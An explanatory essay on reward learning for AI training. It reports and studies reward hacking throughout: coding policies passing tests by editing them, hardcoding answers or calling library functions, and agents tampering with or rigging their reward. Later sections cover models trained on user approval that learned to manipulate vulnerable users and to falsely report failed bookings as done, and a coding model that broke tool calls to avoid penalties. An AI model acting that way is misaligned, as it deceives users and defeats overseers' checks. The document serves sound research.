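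A designer who uses a learned reward model can't check the reward by reading it before training. A careful reader of the boat race's scoring rules could have noticed that they gave no points for progress around the course. Checking the Pong instructions would have revealed no error, even though a reward model fitted only to early clips led the agent to play extremely long volleys.

Second, the reward model changes while the agent trains. If the average predicted reward rises during a run, the policy may have improved, or the reward model may have started giving the same behavior higher scores. An engineer can distinguish these cases by scoring old and new clips with the same version of the model, but that version may score either set incorrectly.

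Learned rewards are also hard to reproduce. Another team can copy a written reward function exactly, but repeating a run with human labels means hiring people, whose habits and working hours will differ. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, annotators mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. Simulated errors at that rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Saving the labels lets a second team refit the same reward model, but a new policy will produce different clips, which the saved labels don't cover.

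A reward model is therefore worth these losses mainly when people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, a short automatic check often captures much of the goal.

### Fixed checks for mathematics and code

The company DeepSeek used such checks to train a reasoning model called R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The first rewarded accuracy, which a program checked by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the model's code on a set of tests. The second rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

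DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. The usual remedy is to update the reward model, but DeepSeek considered retraining too compute-intensive and complicated when a fixed check was available. This is a developer's account of its own experience, and it applies only to reasoning tasks.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the reward had no term for either problem.

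For R1, the model that followed, DeepSeek added a written reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance but made the text easier to read. DeepSeek also brought back reward models for general requests, using another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the labeller for helpfulness. It had V3 judge each pair of answers four times, shuffled the order of the answers, and averaged the results. It kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. DeepSeek's specification therefore included the prompt that now served as the labeller's instructions, as well as the filters.

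The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. It had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Policies exploit fixed checks as well. In *TritonRL* (2025), models had to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, but some passed the unit tests by calling ready-made PyTorch functions instead. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can show whether a software fix passes, but not how the agent produced it. The agent may have found the original programmer's fix in the project's history, or changed the tests.

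A policy can also exploit the small number of tests. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao et al., 2026) describes a task whose program receives a number $a$ and has to find the largest common divisor that certain combinations of $a$ with smaller numbers can have. The public tests used only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number of the form $2^k-1$, but the correct answer for 15 is 5.

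Designers can repair a written check during training, much as people correct a reward model. Lu and colleagues tried this on 256 programming tasks with known weaknesses, such as tests that the policy could edit. When a passing answer showed signs of an exploit, a second language model proposed a change to the task's files. The system accepted the change only if the task description and existing tests stayed intact, the exploit now failed, and known good solutions still passed. Training continued during the repair, and the system did not revoke the reward already given for the exploit. In some runs, the system also copied accepted repairs to similar tasks.

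The table shows the share of training answers that passed by using an exploit and the share of 120 new tasks that the trained policy genuinely solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Time of repairs | Copied to similar tasks | Exploits in training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training | No | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training | Yes | 0.05% | 41.7% |
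| During training | No | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| During training | Yes | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Without copying, repairs before training fixed only nine tasks, because the untrained policy had not yet found most of the weaknesses. Either copying the repairs or making them during training was enough to remove nearly all exploits. Doing both gave the highest share of solved tasks, but its lead over copying repairs made before training is small enough that it could be due to the choice of test tasks.

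The policy had only 4 billion parameters, and the team had first fine-tuned it on 11,000 examples, 3,000 of which showed exploits. The 36.9 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would cheat. The comparison between kinds of repair is more useful because every run started from the same policy.

Repairs can also come too late. In one run, Lu and colleagues started from a policy that already exploited the tests in 88.3 percent of its training answers. Repairs reduced this rate to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the policy still used exploits in 85.7 percent of its attempts at new, unrepaired tasks.

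New tests can also be wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), the correct solution failed 61.9 percent of the repair tests that language models wrote, so using those tests would have penalised the right answer. When a language model judged that a test blocked an exploit, running the code showed otherwise in 30 of the 61 cases that could be checked this way. Lu and colleagues avoided these errors by running every repair on both the exploit and the good solutions. A team can't test a correction to a reward model as directly, because a new label may change the scores of many behaviours at once.

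### Rubrics

Many goals are too loose for a unit test but clear enough to describe in a rubric, which a language model then uses to grade each answer. In a simple version, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets it, and 0 otherwise. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 2 for asking about current medicines, and take away 6 for recommending a dangerous dose. Anyone can read these weights and argue about them. The contractors' guide for Hopper was already close to a rubric, except that people applied it and a network learned from their answers.

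People can read the criteria, but the grader is still a network. If it gives credit for the medicines question whenever an answer contains the word "medicines", the policy can earn 2 points without asking anything useful. The rubric may also omit something important, such as a calm tone. Written criteria do not prevent overoptimisation, as the medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* showed.

A designer can revise a rubric during training by adding a criterion, changing a weight or rewording an item that the grader misreads. The grader can then rescore stored answers without people having to compare them again. Suppose the designer adds a 3-point penalty for alarming language, and the grader finds such language in an answer that had earned 7 points. The answer now earns 4, and its stored reward needs relabelling. The reward is non-stationary here too, but the designer knows which edit to the rubric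 changed it.

To train R1, DeepSeek fitted a safety reward model to 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. Editing those guidelines would not have affected training until someone relabelled the answers and refitted the reward model, whereas an edited rubric takes effect at the next answer.

The test repairs by Lu and colleagues are some evidence that revising written criteria during training can work. But their system could check each repair by running code. To check a revised rubric, a designer would have to ask people whether its scores agree with their judgment, so revising a rubric still requires some human labels.

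### When preferences differ or change

All these methods leave open whose preferences should count, a question that Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside. Suppose 60 percent of labellers always prefer a short answer and 40 percent always prefer a long one. A single reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons gives the short answer a reward that is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if every labeller chose the short answer 60 percent of the time. A policy that maximises this reward writes short answers for everyone, which suits labellers who all slightly prefer them but fails the 40 percent in the divided group who always prefer long ones.

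Because preferences can also change over time, it matters which labels the team keeps. Suppose 90 percent of 3,000 stored labels favour short answers, but people then change their minds and 90 percent of new labels favour long ones. A model fitted to all the labels keeps rewarding short answers until 3,000 new labels have arrived. If the team keeps only the latest 3,000, as Christiano and colleagues did, the switch comes after 1,500 new labels. A frozen model would keep rewarding short answers indefinitely, and a written rule would change as soon as someone edited it.

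Updating a reward model for each new person would be expensive. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a cheaper idea, which is to put some of the person's comparisons into the model's input and let it infer their reward without changing its parameters. They describe each pair of answers by the difference $\tilde\phi$ between their features, and each person by a list of weights $\theta$ on those features. Their simplified network summarises the comparisons as an average, which with unlimited data approaches

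$$\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tfrac{1}{2}\tilde\phi^\top\theta)\,\tilde\phi\big]$$

and then multiplies it by a fixed matrix to estimate $\theta$. The tanh function flattens out for large inputs, so the summary understates strong preferences.

Suppose a person gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, and each comparison varies one of them by one unit. The summaries are then in the ratio 0.96 to 0.46. If the network scales both by the same number so that the brevity weight is 1, it estimates the accuracy weight as 2.1. The person would prefer an answer one unit more accurate and three units less brief, since 4 − 3 is positive, but the network predicts the opposite, since 2.1 − 3 is negative. Using a different multiplier for each summary would help with this person but fail with someone whose weights were reversed.

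Sun and colleagues prove that this network can stay wrong about some people no matter how many comparisons it is trained on. They claim in their introduction that the task is impossible even for more expressive networks, but the proof covers only a single simplified layer. The broader claim also conflicts with the Bradley-Terry formula they use, under which how often people make mistakes indicates how strong their preferences are. A network able to undo the tanh could recover that strength.

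The experiments still show that it can be difficult to predict choices by people from a new group. GPT-2, trained on choices by simulated people from two groups, correctly predicted 92.5 percent of choices by new people from those groups but only 69.4 percent of choices by people from a third group. When the training data also included how long each choice took, the figures were 90.5 and 87.5 percent. Response times help because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. But the simulation generated these times from the same theory that the method assumes, which favours the method.

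With 42 real people choosing between foods, the gains were smaller. After 16 example choices, accuracy on people left out of training was 63.1 percent without response times and 70.5 percent with them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice. A slow answer may come from a close decision or an interruption.

### Comparing the four kinds of reward

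The table compares the options as alternatives, but a developer can combine several, as DeepSeek did for R1.

| | Cost per step or answer | Ease of inspection | Means of correction | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Written check** | Usually little computing and no human time | High for the rule, lower for what its tests miss | Edit the code or add tests, then run them on known good and bad answers | Passing the tests without doing the task |
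| **Rubric** | At least one call to a grading model | High for the criteria, low for the grader | Edit the criteria or replace the grader | Meeting the criteria in form only, or exploiting an omission |
| **Frozen reward model** | One pass through a network, after paying for labels in advance | Low; people can read the instructions and labels but not the fitted rule | None during the run; collect labels and refit before the next one | Overoptimisation as the policy moves away from the labelled behaviour |
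| **Updated reward model** | One pass through a network, plus continued labelling (about one comparison per 9,000 steps in the Atari runs) | Low, and the rule keeps changing | New comparisons of current behaviour | Late, mistaken or inconsistent labels, and instability as the reward changes |

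## When the agent can influence what its reward becomes

People can correct a reward model during training because their judgments of the agent's behaviour change its later rewards. This also means the agent's behaviour can affect what it is later rewarded for. Suppose a tutoring program explains everything at great length and its users get used to this. They start to mark down short answers, the next reward model favours long ones, and the program gets more reward for what it was already doing. A policy can exploit errors in a frozen reward model without changing the model, but an agent whose reward model is updated from feedback could also gain by shifting the reward towards something easy to achieve.

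### The child who chooses whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent for career advice. Whatever the parent answers becomes the child's reward function. The example assumes that a banker's rewards are easier to earn, so the child gets 10 under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function. If the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it learns nothing from the answer and can choose the banker function by asking its mother.

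The general definition starts from a complete history $h_n$, the full record of the agent's actions and observations. Given that record, a reward-learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability to each candidate reward function $R$. Weighting the candidates by these probabilities gives an average reward function:

$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$$

The process is *unriggable* if, from any earlier point $h_m$ in the record, the average that the agent can expect is the same whatever policy $\pi$ it follows. In other words, the sum

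$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

does not depend on $\pi$. Here $\xi$ stands for the agent's prior beliefs about which environment it is in. If the sum does depend on the policy, the process is *riggable*. For the child, the sum is the banker function under the policy of asking the mother and the doctor function under the policy of asking the father.

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. Each possible environment $\mu$ fixes the probabilities of the reward functions through some rule $\eta$, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

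$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The same child can face any of these situations, depending on what it believes about its parents.

| The child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable, but influenceable |
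| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |

If the parents agree, their answer is a fact about the world, and the child can discover it by asking either of them. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child cannot make banking more likely on average by choosing which parent to ask. But whenever the parents disagree, that choice still determines the child's career.

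A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss of reward. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father scores higher under both the banker function (10 against 9) and the doctor function (1 against 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way. For every riggable process, the rewards can be reassigned so that the best policy does.

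### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. It has one reward function for playing white, which gives 1 if white wins, and another for playing black, which gives 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours.

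Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. Without a swap, the agent earns its reward by winning, and it would win about half its games against an equal opponent, ignoring draws. After a swap, it earns its reward by losing, which it can do on purpose in nearly every game. Swapping raises its expected reward from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

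An uninfluenceable process can also lead to bad behaviour if its reward functions are wrong. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function and therefore the same best policy. In the chess example, that policy is still to swap and lose.

### The reward people would have chosen

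Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain using a reward function sealed in an envelope. An agent told to maximise that function cannot change it if somebody wrote it an hour ago, but if somebody will write it in an hour's time, the agent can write its own instead. They therefore have the agent maximise the function that somebody *would* have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but the note would give no information about what somebody would otherwise have written.

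In general, the designer chooses a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that the learning process would have produced under it. The test used a 4 by 3 grid. The agent could collect money, worth 10 under the banker function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function, and each turn reduced the reward by 0.1. The father stood one square away and the mother two. The default policy was to go to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treated her answer as correct. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy.

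| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own learned reward | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to say banker, the ordinary agent still went to ask her, because its reward function changed only if it asked. When both parents were certain to say doctor, it asked neither. Without an answer, it gave each reward function a probability of one half, so it valued taking the money at 4.9, while asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would have brought only 0.7. When it was uncertain what either parent would say, it asked the father because he was closer, and it followed the wrong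 reward whenever the two disagreed.

The counterfactual agent did well partly because the researchers had defined the mother's answer as the correct one. An agent that learns from human comparisons would have to predict judgments that nobody gave.

The remedy also limits what people can do once training has begun. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But a team updates a reward model during training because it can't settle everything in advance.

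### Judging plans by the current reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) change how the agent plans rather than restricting people's ability to change the reward. They use the term *feedback tampering* for an agent's improper influence on how its reward function learns from people. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent receives updates wirelessly from its manufacturer and replaces them with its own update, which always gives the maximum reward.

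One test case is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a user. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function gives reward for rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent that maximises its total reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

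Everitt and colleagues' remedy, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is *current-reward optimisation*. Let $\Theta_t$ be the parameters of the reward function in force at time $t$. At time $k$, the agent compares its plans by the second of these sums instead of the first:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent scores every future state $S_t$ with its current reward function, so a later switch to a more generous one adds nothing to the second sum. But an agent that foresees the correction still has a reason to avoid it, because once corrected it would gather diamonds, which is a loss under its current function. In the example, such an agent avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks.

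Everitt and colleagues remove the agent's reason to avoid or cause a correction by having it plan as if it would keep pursuing its current reward, whatever happens to the reward function. In the example, the agent passes the user, accepts the new reward function and gathers diamonds.

Because of this indifference, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out. It also won't protect its reward function from accidental damage, and it can't prepare for a correction it has good reason to expect. The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, for instance, the agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative. An agent that never tampers with its reward function can also still pursue a badly specified reward.

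Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat people's feedback as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function. These agents plan for corrections, and under similar assumptions their only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. That could still lead to harm, such as forceful questioning of the user. The agents may also dismiss a genuine correction if the designer has misjudged how people's feedback relates to their preferences. One suggested compromise combines the two approaches, so the agent learns from feedback in this way but is indifferent to people replacing the learning process itself.

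### Whether ordinary training rewards influence

The training runs described so far resemble the indifferent agent more than the one that plans for changes to its reward. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari runs, each of the 16 copies of the game took about 36 steps a second. If a new label takes half a minute to affect the reward, that is a delay of about 1,090 steps. With a discount rate of 0.99, a reward that far ahead counts for less than 1/50,000 of an immediate one. The policy therefore received almost no credit for how its behaviour affected later versions of the reward model.

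In RLHF for language models, the return usually covers only one answer, so the policy's objective doesn't include any gain from changing what a labeller will prefer next month. This would change if a company trained an assistant to maximise a user's approval over many months while refitting the reward to that user's ratings. The return would then include the effects of early conversations on later ratings.

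An agent trained on a short-horizon return can still have a reason to influence people, because its answer can affect the person who is about to judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that labellers in standard RLHF judge an answer after reading it. Flattery or a confident tone may raise the score immediately, without any planning beyond that answer.

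### When people change

Carroll and colleagues model a person whose reward function depends on a state of mind $\theta$, which the agent's actions can alter. In their main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates them at −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. If the system keeps showing them, the ratings Bob gives at each step add up to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises this sum has an incentive to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

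The paper proves a general version of this for a simple class of cases, where one action can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best average without it, switching is optimal over a long enough horizon.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less worthwhile, but it also makes the agent overlook delayed harms. For example, clickbait gets clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead recommends it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

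It is also unclear whose judgment the reward should follow when a person changes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, five of which appear below.

| Whose judgment sets the reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | It can lock in preferences the person might outgrow |
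| The person as they would have been without the system | It gives up improvements that the system could bring |
| Every possible version of the person, who must all find the result at least as good as the system doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

None of the eight avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution. The problem also limits how much new labels can help. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a team first learns his reward function, the team's system will keep him one. Regularly refitting the reward model may not help, because Bob will keep asking for the same material, and the new labels will accurately reflect a preference that the system has maintained.

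### Influence without a plan

An agent can also learn to influence its later rewards when its objective ignores them, because another part of the training process selects for the effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that change the distribution of their own inputs, such as a news recommender that drives away the users it can't predict. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learning algorithm still would not learn the behaviour. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

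In one of the researchers' tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount rate to 0, so the agent should ignore the next step and defect, as a standard policy-gradient algorithm did.

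Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. A learner that had cooperated on the previous step collected the extra reward, so it was more likely to survive and be copied. Although each learner still ignored the future, selection favoured those whose past behaviour had improved their present situation.

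Cooperation can also emerge without selection. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs with a discount rate of 0 and no population. The agent usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperative steps followed cooperation and gave a reward of 0, while most of its defections followed defection and gave a reward of −0.5. Q-learning therefore estimated a higher value for cooperating, although the difference in reward came from the previous action.

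A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner collects the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most settings, though cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping did not work in the team's simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At accuracies above 60 percent, it caused larger shifts than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The simulation assumed that articles change their readers, so the result shows that selection can speed up such change, but not how much real readers would change.

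A similar selection could occur in chatbot development. If a company trains several policies, releases each for a month and keeps the one with the highest ratings in the final week, it favours any policy that has made its users easier to please. This can happen without any policy planning it, and current-reward optimisation within each run would not prevent it.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when its reward comes from the people it talks to. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each iteration, the latest policy held conversations, a second language model supplied the ratings, and an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization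 (KTO) updated the policy on the good and bad examples.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. When users wanted support for drug use or violence, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, since they could not see the error. Similar effects appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

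In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such answers. The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning they would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. The background information in each conversation described gameable users as gullible or overdependent, but the effect also appeared without that description.

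Such targeting is hard to detect and prevent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the model trained with 2 percent gameable users. Adding safety data until it made up as much as 75 percent of the training set did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false confirmations in the booking task, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead.

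Most of these results concern users whose ratings are flawed more than users whose ratings change. The simulated users followed fixed rules, and in two of the four kinds of task they rated a single reply, so the policy could not affect any later rating. Only the tasks about risky choices tested influence over later feedback. In those tasks, users who followed bad advice had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce much more harm than one or two steps did. The study is good evidence that a policy can find and target people whose ratings reward harm, but weak evidence that it can steer people's feedback over the long term. Paid annotators are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about the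 person who will judge its answer.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off when they optimised language models for audience approval. In a sales task, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. The audiences were again simulated, so the result does not show how often real customers would reward deception.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real users' conversations with the potential to disempower them, roughly by weakening their own judgment or control. For every type of disempowerment in the study, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. A reward model fitted to such ratings could learn to favour these conversations, much as user ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. But this is a correlation across existing conversations, and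 it doesn't show that training on the ratings would make the problem worse.

The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live interactions with users. Its *real time rl for composer* describes a simpler way for a policy to affect its feedback. The training system used to discard any example with an incorrect tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because part of its reward came from the edits it made.

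In both cases, Composer's behaviour determined which of its failures received a penalty, so it did not have to change anyone's preferences. The Atari procedure of Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs of clips that people could not compare, so behaviour that confused people could similarly escape their judgment.
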